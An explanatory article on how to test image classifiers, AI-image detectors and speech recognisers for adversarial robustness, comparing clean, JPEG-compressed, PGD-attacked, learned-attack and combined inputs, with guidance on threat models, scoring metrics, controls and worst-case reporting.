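# Testing adversarial robustness on clean, compressed, attacked and combined inputs

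## What are the five kinds of test input, and why use them all?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when somebody has altered its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories, but the same methods apply to speech recognisers and detectors of AI-generated images and video. A tester takes a set of inputs with known answers, prepares them in several ways, called conditions, then runs the model on each version and counts the correct answers.

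A full set of tests uses five kinds of input: untouched inputs; compressed inputs; inputs attacked by projected gradient descent (PGD), an optimiser that alters each input in many small steps; inputs attacked by a neural network trained for the purpose; and inputs put through some combination of compression and attack. Compression is included because few pictures reach a deployed model without it. Digital cameras save JPEG files, and websites and messaging services commonly compress them again.

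### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a label. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, x is a list of 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. The model computes a score for each possible label and returns the one with the highest score. During training, a developer adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, L(f(x), y), which is small when the true label y scores much higher than the others and large when another label scores much higher than y. The gradient guides this adjustment. It is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little.

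An attacker can compute the same kind of slopes with the weights fixed and the pixel values allowed to vary. The sign of each slope gives the direction to shift that pixel value to raise the loss. A tiny shift in one value has almost no effect, but there are 150,528 values and the effects add up. In a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, shifting every value by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but over short distances they often behave enough like linear models for a single step like this to fool them. This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and PGD is a related attack that takes many steps.

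An attack produces an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates early instances of such attacks to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently showed that gradient-based optimisation could find such inputs for neural networks. When the input is an image, a person still recognises what it shows. Researchers have also produced audio that closely resembles an existing recording but that speech recognition software transcribes as any sentence the attacker chooses.

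### The threat model

"Robust" means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a threat model matters for scientific method as much as for security, because without one no experiment could properly contradict a claim of robustness.

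An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Sometimes only one kind of error is useful to the attacker. For example, someone who writes malicious software wants a detector to classify it as harmless, and someone who generates an image may want a detector to classify it as a photograph.

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has little or no such information and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs, which can be full scores or just labels. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Black-box attackers can also use a transfer attack, in which they build an adversarial example on their own model and try it on the target.

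Evaluators give attackers white-box access even though this is unrealistically generous for many deployed systems. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives the usual reason, that white-box access permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement of a defence. Another reason is Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a key is public. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract, such as fresh random numbers for every query. A fixed random vector added to the model's output does not qualify, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction. Carlini and colleagues also say that robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but not the reverse.

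The budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. In image research it usually limits the change to any single pixel value, written as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the list of changes. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Software commonly divides by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1, and papers quote ε on that scale. A budget of ε = 8/255, about 0.031, therefore allows a change of up to eight levels in either direction. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since values can't fall below zero. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can change all of them at once.

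The scale of an attack budget is easy to misread. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, used budgets from 0.01 to 0.1 on pixel values that ran from −1 to 1. Their largest budget is therefore about 13 levels out of 255, but a reader who assumed the usual range of 0 to 1 would compute about 25. Unequal budgets can also make a comparison between conditions unfair. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026), which studies attacks on already compressed images, describes its budgets as identical across settings. However, its listed defaults are a budget of 2/255 and five steps for ordinary PGD, and a budget of 0.02 (just over five levels) and ten steps for PGD after JPEG. If the experiments used those defaults, some of the extra damage after JPEG came from the larger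 budget and additional steps.

Limiting how much an attack can change each pixel is a convenience. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited and say it matches real threats imperfectly. They defend it because it is precise, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under looser rules. Real attackers seem to use cruder methods. In a case NIST reports, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

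### What JPEG does to a picture

Lossy compression makes a file smaller by discarding detail that people are unlikely to miss. The most familiar method for photographs is JPEG, which dates back to *Information technology* (1992), a recommendation of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) that is still in force.

The encoder first converts red, green and blue into one channel for brightness and two for colour. It then usually reduces the resolution of the colour channels, often by half in each direction, because the eye sees less detail in colour than in brightness. Next it cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values. The discrete cosine transform turns each block's 64 values into 64 frequency coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern. The first coefficient represents the block's average level, and the others run from broad gradients to fine checkerboards. The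 transform itself loses almost nothing. The main loss comes when the encoder divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are generally larger for the fine patterns, and most of those coefficients round to zero. A final stage packs the numbers without further loss. To display the picture, a decoder multiplies each number by its step size and reverses the other stages.

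In one grey block from a real image, the average-level coefficient was 235.6 and its step size was 16. Dividing gives 14.7, which rounds to 15, and the decoder multiplies 15 by 16 to get 240. A neighbouring coefficient of size 1.0 had a step size of 11, so it rounded to 0 and the decoder could not recover it. Six of the 64 coefficients were still nonzero after rounding, and storing the block took 31 bits instead of 512. After decoding, the corner pixel had changed from 139 to 144.

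That is a change of five levels, within the eight that ε = 8/255 allows, so compression and attack can alter a pixel by similar amounts. They differ in how the changes are arranged. JPEG's rounding errors depend on the picture and the quantization table, not on the model, whereas a white-box attacker uses the model's gradient to choose each change.

Users set the strength of compression with a quality factor, commonly a number up to 100. A lower number means larger rounding steps. The standard doesn't prescribe a table of step sizes, so the same setting in two programs can produce different pictures. Two compliant decoders may also return slightly different pixels from the same file. Repeating a test therefore requires the name of the software as well as the quality factor.

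Learned compressors replace the fixed cosine transform with two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder, trained on many images to keep files small and reconstructions close to the originals. Some developers also train the decoder for realism, so that it fills in plausible texture where compression has removed detail.

### The five conditions in one notation

In the conditions below, C means compressing an input and then decompressing it, and G is a network trained to produce adversarial examples.

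| Condition | Output to score | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | f(x) | How often is the model right on inputs that nobody has altered for the test? |
| Compressed | f(C(x)) | How much accuracy does ordinary handling cost? |
| PGD | f(x+δ) | How many answers survive a search for failures on each input separately? |
| Learned | f(G(x)) | Can a trained network find failures in a single pass, without a new search? |
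| Combined | f(C(x+δ)) or f(C(x)+η) | Does an attack still work after compression, or on an input already compressed? |

In the PGD condition, δ differs from one input to the next. The learned attack should have the same budget, so that no value in G(x) differs from the corresponding value in x by more than ε. The two combined forms need separate symbols for the attacker's change because the attacker starts from a different image in each. In f(C(x+δ)) the attacker changes the original image before it is compressed, while in f(C(x)+η) the attacker changes the compressed image. In the second form, if compression has moved a pixel by five levels and the attacker adds eight in the same direction, the pixel ends up 13 levels from the original, even though the attacker has stayed within the budget. A test result labelled only "JPEG plus PGD" is ambiguous because it leaves out the order, which affects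 much more than this sum.

"Clean" images receive no further processing, but most photographs in research collections were already JPEG files. Images in other conditions can also be compressed without being labelled as such. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, point out that they distribute their benchmark images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so their noisy images also have slight compression damage.

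The combined condition needs its own test because compression and attacks interact too irregularly for a tester to work out the result from the compressed and attacked scores. Rounding can help the model by wiping out an attacker's small changes, but it can also remove details the model relied on. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested the second possibility by placing a learned compressor called CRDR in front of 11 leading models from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers built to resist attacks. Under PGD, the compressor lowered the accuracy of all 11, although it helps standard models. The paper suggests that either compression discards the features these models have learned to use, or the models have been overfitted to clean images and to exactly the noise PGD makes, but it does not settle which explanation is right.

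This set of five is useful but is not an official standard, and other researchers divide the field differently. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) uses four conditions: clean images, an average over five common corruptions, an average over FGSM attacks and an average over PGD attacks, with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. JPEG is one of the five corruptions, so the average does not show the effect of compression alone. The four conditions also include no learned attack and no combined condition. NIST provides shared vocabulary and a classification of attacks but does not specify a test suite.

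### Average case and worst case

The compressed and attacked conditions measure different quantities, for which Hendrycks and Dietterich give the usual definitions. Corruption robustness is the average probability that the model is correct, E_c[P(f(c(x)) = y)], over corruptions c drawn roughly as often as they occur in the world. Adversarial robustness is the minimum probability, min_δ P(f(x+δ) = y), over all changes δ within a small budget. Taken literally, this second formula applies the same δ to every input. Carlini and colleagues instead find the highest loss L for each input and then average, E[max L(f(x′), y)], where x′ ranges over everything within the budget of x. PGD approximates this per-input maximum.

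Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to measure the average case. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including JPEG compression, fog, motion blur and sensor noise, at five severities to a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their results show why a score on clean images cannot replace one on corrupted images. The network ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of clean images, compared with 43.5% for the older AlexNet. ResNet-50 also made fewer errors on corrupted images, but its error rate rose slightly more under corruption, scoring 105 on a scale where AlexNet's rise is set at 100.

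Random testing of this kind will hardly ever find a rare failure. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An attacker searches for failures deliberately. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) provides an extreme case, measured by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The study's retrained models scored between 84% and 92% on clean inputs, depending on how they had been trained. Under 20-step PGD with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, the model trained only on clean data got none of 10,000 inputs right. Measured robust accuracy can still be too high, because an exact search for the worst change usually takes too much computation. The figure reflects only the changes the attack found, and a better attack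 can only lower it.

Training a model to resist one kind of perturbation does not necessarily make it resist another. Laugros and colleagues tested this early on with small ResNet-18 networks and five broad classes of animal. They divided accuracy on altered images by accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means no loss. Training on a wide mix of common perturbations raised the average score on them from 0.85 to 0.97, but raised the score under white-box PGD only from 0.00 to 0.01. Training on PGD examples raised the PGD score to 0.42 and left the average for common perturbations at 0.85. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

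"Independent" is a little too strong for the paper's own figures. The average stayed at 0.85 because gains and losses cancelled out. The PGD-trained model rose from 0.81 to 0.95 on Gaussian noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 on blur, but fell from 0.87 to 0.75 on reduced contrast and from 0.89 to 0.81 on shifted images. The experiment does establish that neither score predicts the other.

Other results are mixed. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 29.1% of ImageNet-C images correctly, against 39.2% for an ordinary one. Much of that gap exists because the adversarially trained network was weaker overall, with 60.5% accuracy on clean images against about 75%. Dividing by clean accuracy, as Laugros and colleagues would, gives 0.48 for the adversarially trained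 network and 0.52 for the ordinary one. Hendrycks and Dietterich, however, found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence other researchers had already broken, cut the rate at which a model's answers flipped under common small perturbations by 41%.

There is less evidence on JPEG compression. Laugros and colleagues dropped compression from their test set because it barely hurt their standard model, which kept more than 97% of its clean accuracy, so their finding does not cover compression. Rusak and colleagues tested an adversarially trained model on the full ImageNet dataset and saw a slight decline on JPEG images, but they note that Kang and colleagues had found an improvement on a subset of 100 classes. A tester who needs to know how a given model handles compression has to run the compression-only condition on that model.

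## How is such a test laid out and scored?

A tester records the results in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each condition. A defence needs at least two rows, one for the model with the defence and one for the same model without it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, by Dong, Fu and colleagues, tests eight models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Part of its grid follows, with accuracy in per cent and a budget of 8/255. The attack is the basic iterative method (BIM), which is nearly the same as PGD but has no random starting point.

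| Model | Clean | BIM built on another model | BIM with white-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.6 | 70.3 | 0.0 |
| JPEG defence | 80.9 | 58.9 | 3.2 |
| Trained on PGD examples | 87.3 | 70.2 | 48.3 |

The JPEG defence compresses every input before classifying it, so its "clean" score is a compression-only score, f(C(x)). The JPEG model scored 11.7 points below the undefended one before any attack and 11.4 points below it under the transfer attack, which lowered each model's score by about 22 points. Without the clean column, a reader might attribute the gap under attack to compression helping the attacker. The two defences differ much more when the attacker has white-box access.

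*RobustBench* (2020) points out that in a few cases Dong and colleagues measured higher robustness than the defences' own papers had reported, which suggests that some of the attacks they used were too weak.

### What each column has to specify

A column heading such as "PGD" leaves out most of what another tester would need to repeat the run.

| Column | What to fix and report |
|---|---|
| Clean | Which inputs and how many; resizing, cropping and file format |
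| Compressed | Codec (the compression method), software and version; quality factor; treatment of the colour channels; number of compressions |
| Random noise | Distribution and size of the noise; draws per input |
| PGD | Budget and pixel scale; number and size of steps; restarts (new searches from different random points); what the attacker knows |
| Learned attack | The attacking network and its training data; the model it trained against; the budget and how the tester enforces it |
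| Attack, then compression | Settings for both; whether the attacker knows the codec and quality; budget measured before compression |
| Compression, then attack | Settings for both; whether the budget counts from the original or the compressed image; whether saving the result compresses it again |

Where the budget applies depends on who handles the image and when. In *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026), an attacker targeting a learned compressor may change only the input image. A trusted party then compresses, stores and transmits it, so the attacker can't tamper with the compressed data.

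The usual labels for an attacker's knowledge are too coarse when a model has several parts. In *Keep It Real*, a "black-box" attacker may use the classifier's gradients but doesn't know that a compressor processes the input first. A "gray-box" attacker can run the compressor but can't compute gradients through it, and a "white-box" attacker can also compute those gradients. Under the more common definition, even this black-box attacker would have white-box access to the classifier. It is safer to list what the attacker knows about the classifier, the codec and the codec's settings.

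A learned attack needs the same care, because a network trained to fool one model may do much worse against another. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) specifies that its learned attack was designed for the model under test. It lists that attack alongside PGD with 20 and 100 steps, a transfer attack and random search. If the attacking network had been trained against a different model, the learned attack's column would measure how well the attack transfers to the model under test.

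Publishing the code helps show what the tester ran. HEART's *How To Apply JPEG Compression Defense*, a tutorial for a model-testing library, gives the PGD budget as 0.05 in its text and 0.1 in its code, so anyone who followed the text would run the attack with half the budget used in the code.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives a good example of how to state a result: 90% accuracy against an attacker with full white-box access who may change each pixel value by up to 0.031. For a test with compression, the statement should also include the codec, the quality factor and the order of operations.

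### Controls

Every column should use the same inputs. Otherwise, a difference between two columns may only mean that one set of images was harder. Using the same inputs also lets the tester check which images each attack succeeded on, which matters for the worst-case score below.

Random noise of the same size as the attack shows how much of the damage comes from the size of the change alone. If noise within 8/255 lowers accuracy by two points and a learned attack within the same limit lowers it by three, the attacking network has learned very little. Noise can also expose a faulty attack, because random changes shouldn't fool the model on images where the attack failed. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per input and checking that they succeed less often than the white-box attack.

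The undefended model serves a similar purpose. If an attack can't break an unprotected classifier, its failure against a protected one isn't evidence that the defence works. Carlini and colleagues also recommend removing the parts of a defence that are meant to protect the model, then attacking what remains. If the attack still fails, some other part is probably interfering with it.

A comparison should change one thing at a time, so to isolate the effect of compression, a tester has to keep the network fixed and change only the input. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) reports 81.59% accuracy under FGSM for a network retrained on JPEG 2000 images (a later format than ordinary JPEG) and 62.72% for the original network. It attributes the gap to suppression of the attack. But the two networks had different training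 data, and retraining alone may have changed how the network responds to FGSM.

The compression-only condition has to use exactly the same compression as the combined condition. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* lists a default JPEG quality of 25 for compression alone but 55 for compression followed by PGD. If the experiments used those defaults, the compression-only condition is not a valid baseline for the combined one, because its images were compressed much more heavily.

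*DRIFT* (2026) handles this control well. It attacks models that control robots by placing an adversarial patch in the camera image, then tests whether JPEG weakens the attack. At each of five quality settings from 95 to 10, it measured how often the robot completed its task both with and without the patch, and computed

attack success = (success without patch − success with patch) / success without patch.

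Without the patch, the robots succeeded in 71% to 100% of attempts at every quality level. Compression ruining their vision therefore can't explain why the attack succeeded less often at low quality.

### Accuracy and attack success rate

Accuracy counts every input, but the attack success rate usually has a smaller denominator. For an untargeted attack, Dong and colleagues define it as the share of originally correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers instead count any change of label as a success, even if the model was wrong before the attack.

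In an invented test on 100 images, a model classifies 90 correctly when they are clean. PGD makes it misclassify 50 of those, leaving 40 correct, so the robust accuracy is 40%. The attack success rate is 50/90, or 56%, by the definition of Dong and colleagues. For the same run, dividing the 50 successes by all 100 images gives 50%, and also counting the ten images that were already wrong as successes gives 60%.

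Attack success rate can also make a poor model look better than it is. Suppose a second model classifies only 50 images correctly when clean and 40 under PGD. Its attack success rate is 20%, far below the first model's 56%, even though both have the same robust accuracy. Reporting clean and robust accuracy together avoids this problem. In a combined condition, the tester also has to say whether "originally correct" means correct on the clean image or on the compressed one, because the first definition counts errors caused by compression as attack successes.

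Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis*, found a case where mixed denominators reversed a result. DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, reported a 39% success rate for a simple attack against one defended model and only 16.3% for an attack that the original research had shown to be much more effective. But the 39% came from just 134 images that had already fooled an undefended model, while the 16.3% came from all 1,000. The simple attack had therefore succeeded on about 52 images and the stronger one on 163.

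### Scores for detectors and speech recognisers

A detector of AI-generated images typically returns a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which an image counts as generated. Recall is the share of generated images that score above the threshold. It means little without the false-positive rate, the share of real images that also score above it, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. The tester should choose the threshold on separate clean images, for example to give a 1% false-positive rate, and use it for every condition. Adjusting it for each condition would assume that the user knows which attack to expect.

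AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUC can stay high even when a detector fails completely at the threshold it uses. Suppose real images all score 0.1 and generated ones 0.9, with a threshold of 0.5. If an attack lowers the generated images' scores to 0.4, they still rank above every real image and AUC remains 1, but recall drops from 100% to zero. It's best to report both AUC and recall at the chosen threshold.

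Speech recognition uses the word error rate, (S + D + I)/N, where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn off the kitchen lights" and the software writes "turn on the lights", there is one substitution and one deletion in five words, an error rate of 40%. Insertions can push the rate above 100%. A high rate shows that an untargeted attack worked. For a targeted attack, the tester should compare the transcript with the sentence the attacker wanted, because an attack can ruin a transcript without producing that sentence.

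### Image quality

Testers often add a measure of how much the picture has changed. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 10·log₁₀(255²/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared change in the pixel values. A higher PSNR means the picture is closer to the original. If an attack moves every value by eight levels, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is about 30 decibels. Random noise that moves every value by eight levels has the same PSNR, so PSNR doesn't measure how a change affects the model.

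MS-SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure at several scales, and LPIPS compares the features that a trained network extracts from the two pictures. *Keep It Real* warns that all three measures correlate poorly with human perception. They are still useful for checking that two attacks made changes of similar size, provided the tester names the reference image. When an image is compressed and then attacked, PSNR against the original includes the damage from JPEG, while PSNR against the compressed image measures only the attack's changes.

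### Sampling error

A test on 1,000 images only estimates a model's accuracy on all the images it might see. The standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of independent inputs, and the 95% margin of error is about twice that. At 50% accuracy, the margin is about ±10 points with 100 inputs, ±3.1 with 1,000 and ±1 with 10,000. The HEART tutorial uses five images, which is enough to demonstrate the software but far too few to measure how well a defence works.

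Using the same inputs in every row makes comparisons more precise. Suppose two models each score near 50% on 1,000 images and disagree on only 60 of them, with the first model right on 40 and the second on 20, which gives the first a two-point lead. Testing each model on a separate sample of 1,000 images would give that lead a margin of error of about ±4.4 points. Testing both on the same images reduces the margin to ±1.5 points, so the lead is probably real.

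These margins cover only the choice of inputs, not the variation from training and random attacks. When Carlini ran DeepSec's own FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, enough to make many of the platform's comparisons statistically insignificant. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* gives the mean and standard deviation over five random seeds, though it cautions against treating them as formal measures of uncertainty. Within one attack, however, an image counts as broken if any restart breaks it, because an attacker can keep whichever restart works.

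### The worst case for each input

The same reasoning applies to different attacks. In the invented test, PGD broke 50 of the 90 correctly classified images. A learned attack broke 40 of the same 90, including 20 that PGD also broke.

| | Survives the learned attack | Falls to the learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Survives PGD | 20 | 20 |
| Falls to PGD | 30 | 20 |

Accuracy is 40% under PGD and 50% under the learned attack, for a mean of 45%. But an attacker who can try both breaks 70 images and leaves only 20 classified correctly, so the mean is more than twice the accuracy against that attacker. The two accuracies alone are compatible with any number from 0 to 40 images classified correctly under both attacks, so the tester has to save the result for every image under every attack.

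Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-input score and give its formula as a mean over inputs of the minimum over attacks. They add that the score under the strongest single attack is often very close to it. That is likely when the attacks resemble each other, but the gap can be wide when they differ. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) tested a model against three attacks, which respectively limited the sum of all the pixel changes (ℓ1), the square root of the sum of their squares (ℓ2) and the largest single change (ℓ∞). On CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, 28.40% of images survived the ℓ1 attack but only 18.23% survived all three.

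DeepSec instead ranked defences by their average accuracy over all its attacks. Carlini explained that an average of 60% describes an attacker who picks a type of limit at random (ℓ∞ half the time, ℓ2 45% of the time and a limit on the number of changed pixels 5% of the time), picks a random attack of that type, and fails in 60% of cases, which is not how any attacker would behave. Relying on the average also led DeepSec to highlight one defence as the most secure on CIFAR-10, although stronger attacks had already shown it to be weaker than another defence under every type of limit. A separate fault was that DeepSec built its attacks on undefended models and replayed them on the defended ones.

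*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) is the largest demonstration of the gap between average and worst case. It tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations. The attacks include pixel changes under the three limits above, colour shifts, small distortions of shape and two attacks based on JPEG. Dai and colleagues divided each model's accuracy under an attack by that of a small network trained against the same attack, then multiplied by 100, to put easy and hard attacks on one scale.

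The best average score was 67.76 and the best worst-case score was 3.30. Since the comparison network can't exceed 100% accuracy, a score of 3.30 means that the model got at most 3.3% of images right under its worst attack. Guessing among ten classes gives 10%, so every model did worse than chance under its worst attack. The three models with the best worst-case scores ranked only fourth to sixth by average, so choosing by average would have meant choosing a different model. Even this worst case is lenient, because it uses the single most damaging attack for the whole set of images and doesn't let the attacker choose a different attack for each image.

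A single entry on the list can decide the minimum, which is a weakness of that measure. When Dai and colleagues trained a model for longer, its overall worst-case score fell entirely because of the elastic attack, which warps the picture. The worst-case scores for all the other attack types rose. A tester should therefore publish the individual columns as well as the minimum. Many still publish only the average. For example, *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compares its method with others on MultiRobustBench by clean accuracy, average score and amount of computation.

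### Curves over the budget

A single budget can mislead in the same way as a single attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used attacks that look for the smallest change that breaks an image. For each image, they kept the smallest change found by any attack in their pool. They then plotted, for each budget ε, the share of images that needed a larger change. The curve gives the per-input worst case at every budget.

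They report the kind of detail a reader needs: a fixed set of 1,000 images for each model, 500 steps per attack, five restarts with listed random seeds, and the number of passes through the model. They found that rankings made with AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, depended heavily on the attack budget, ε. As ε moved beyond its usual value, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places under the ℓ2 limit. Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by the area under the curve, which avoids an arbitrary choice of ε. Because this averages over budgets, a buyer who cares about a particular budget should still read the curve at that point.

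### Searching over combinations

A worst case over the columns covers only the combinations the tester thought to run. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) automates part of the search for damaging combinations. Its composite attack applies up to six changes one after another: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and an ordinary ℓ∞ attack. For each image, it adjusts the strength of every change by gradient steps, as PGD does, and searches for the most damaging order. To avoid trying all 720 possible orders of six changes, the method first blends the changes using adjustable weights, raises the weights that increase the model's loss, and then converts the weights into a definite order.

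The order of the changes affected accuracy. A model trained on PGD examples got 87.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, 10.8% after all six changes in random order, and 3.7% after the same six in an order found by search. Some of the drop from 87.0% is expected, because six changes with separate budgets give the attacker much more freedom than one. Comparing the two orders is fairer because both allow the same changes.

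Hsiung and colleagues also ranked ten leading models and found only a weak correlation, 0.36 to 0.38, between the rankings under AutoAttack and under their composite attacks. They conclude that standard rankings are incomplete. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The rankings from their own random and searched attack orders correlated even less, at 0.16, and with ten models all of these correlations could be due to chance.

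Compression is not one of the six changes. One codec and one attack can be applied in only two orders, so a tester can run both and count the images the model still classifies correctly after each.

### When an average is the right score

Averages are suitable when nobody chooses the conditions to cause harm and the frequency of each condition is known. Dai and colleagues include this case in their framework. Suppose 70% of the pictures reaching a classifier have been compressed once and 30% twice, and its accuracy is 88% on the first group and 80% on the second. The expected accuracy is 0.7 × 88 + 0.3 × 80 = 85.6%. For a service worried about ordinary uploads, this is a better guide than the minimum of 80%.

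The weights need a basis. A plain mean over 15 corruptions treats fog and JPEG compression as equally common, which is wrong for nearly every user. The frequencies of attacks will also change, because attackers will switch to whatever works.

Many real settings contain both kinds of uncertainty. For example, a website may choose the compression quality at random after an attacker uploads a picture. The tester should then average the scores over the qualities for each candidate attack and take the lowest average. If the attacker can find out the quality in advance, the tester should instead take the score under the worst attack at each quality and average those scores. The second result can't be higher than the first, because the attacker knows more.

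## What does compression alone do to accuracy?

How much accuracy a model loses to compression depends mainly on which image features it needs. A model that recognises animals can rely on shapes and coarse textures, which mostly survive compression, and Laugros and colleagues' standard model lost very little accuracy. The loss can be larger on tiny images, as it was for Dong and colleagues' JPEG defence.

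Detectors of AI-generated media are more vulnerable to compression. A good generated image looks real to a person, so the detector has to rely on faint traces, often in the fine detail that JPEG discards first. Much of the recent evidence on compression without an attacker comes from studies of these detectors.

### Lost detail and new artefacts

In libjpeg, the most common JPEG software, the rounding steps at quality 50 are about twice as large as at 75 and five times as large as at 90. For the finest pattern in a brightness block, the usual step is 20 at quality 90, 50 at quality 75 and 99 at quality 50. A coefficient of 28 is therefore rounded to 20 at quality 90, to 50 at quality 75 and to 0 at quality 50, where the pattern disappears completely.

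Some traces of image generators survive stronger compression. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) passed real photographs through part of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which left excess energy at the highest frequencies. JPEG compression reduced that energy at each step from quality 90 to 60, but the excess was still visible at 60.

Compression also adds patterns. JPEG rounds each block of 8 by 8 values separately, so heavy compression leaves false edges where blocks meet. In *FAIR*, Haque, Murshed and colleagues (2026) retrained PatchCraft, a detector that examines small patches of texture, with extra information about each picture's large-scale layout. At quality 95, the retrained detector was 18.55 points more accurate than the original, but at quality 50 it was less accurate. They suggest that the retrained version relies more on structure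 and mistakes block edges for it. They did not test this explanation separately, and the same method made a second detector, AIDE, more accurate at every quality.

### Image detectors at four levels of compression

In *DailyBench*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 14 detectors on real photographs and pictures from one generator, Qwen-Image. They tested the detectors on pictures from seven generators and an equal number of real photographs, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the detectors, averaged over the seven generators.

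| Detector | No added compression | Quality 90 | Quality 75 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPD | 96.0 | 95.9 | 95.2 | 88.7 |
| LTD | 92.8 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 78.3 |
| NPR | 89.0 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 67.8 |
| DDA | 84.0 | 83.9 | 77.9 | 57.1 |
| ForgeLens | 76.5 | 83.7 | 70.3 | 54.9 |
| OmniAID | 73.6 | 72.5 | 73.4 | 73.4 |

(NPR's figure at quality 75 is the mean of its seven per-generator scores. The benchmark's summary gives 77.7, which is AIDE's score at quality 90 and looks like a copying error.)

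At quality 90, 12 of the 14 detectors scored within two points of their uncompressed accuracy. At quality 50, all but OmniAID and LOTA had lost between 5.6 and 26.9 points, and LOTA had little accuracy to lose because it started at 55%. NPR and LTD showed almost no loss at quality 75, so a test that stopped there would have missed their decline. Stable detectors aren't necessarily the most accurate, since OmniAID barely changed but was still well behind FPD, which Jiang and colleagues designed themselves, at quality 50.

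ForgeLens's average accuracy rose by seven points at quality 90, but that average is misleading because the results differed sharply between generators. Accuracy rose from 69.4% to 85.6% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and fell from 99.1% to 78.1% on GPT-Image 2. Without compression, ForgeLens had recognised 99% of the real photographs in the Stable Diffusion test but only 40% of the generated pictures. To average 85.6% after compression, it must have recognised at least 71% of the generated pictures, even if it classified every real photograph correctly. Light compression therefore made it classify many more of these generated pictures as fake. For GPT-Image 2, Jiang and colleagues report only the average of the two classes after compression, so we can't tell whether ForgeLens began to miss fakes or to flag real photographs.

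### Opposite errors behind one figure

The same benchmark shows an extreme case of this problem in a test without added compression. The versions of UniFD and LOTA released by their developers had almost the same average accuracy, 49.78% and 49.77%. UniFD correctly classified about 99% of real photographs and under 1% of generated pictures, while LOTA correctly classified about 8% of real photographs and 91% of generated pictures. On a website where 1% of pictures are generated, UniFD would be right about 98% of the time and LOTA about 9%, but UniFD would still be useless because it would miss nearly every generated picture.

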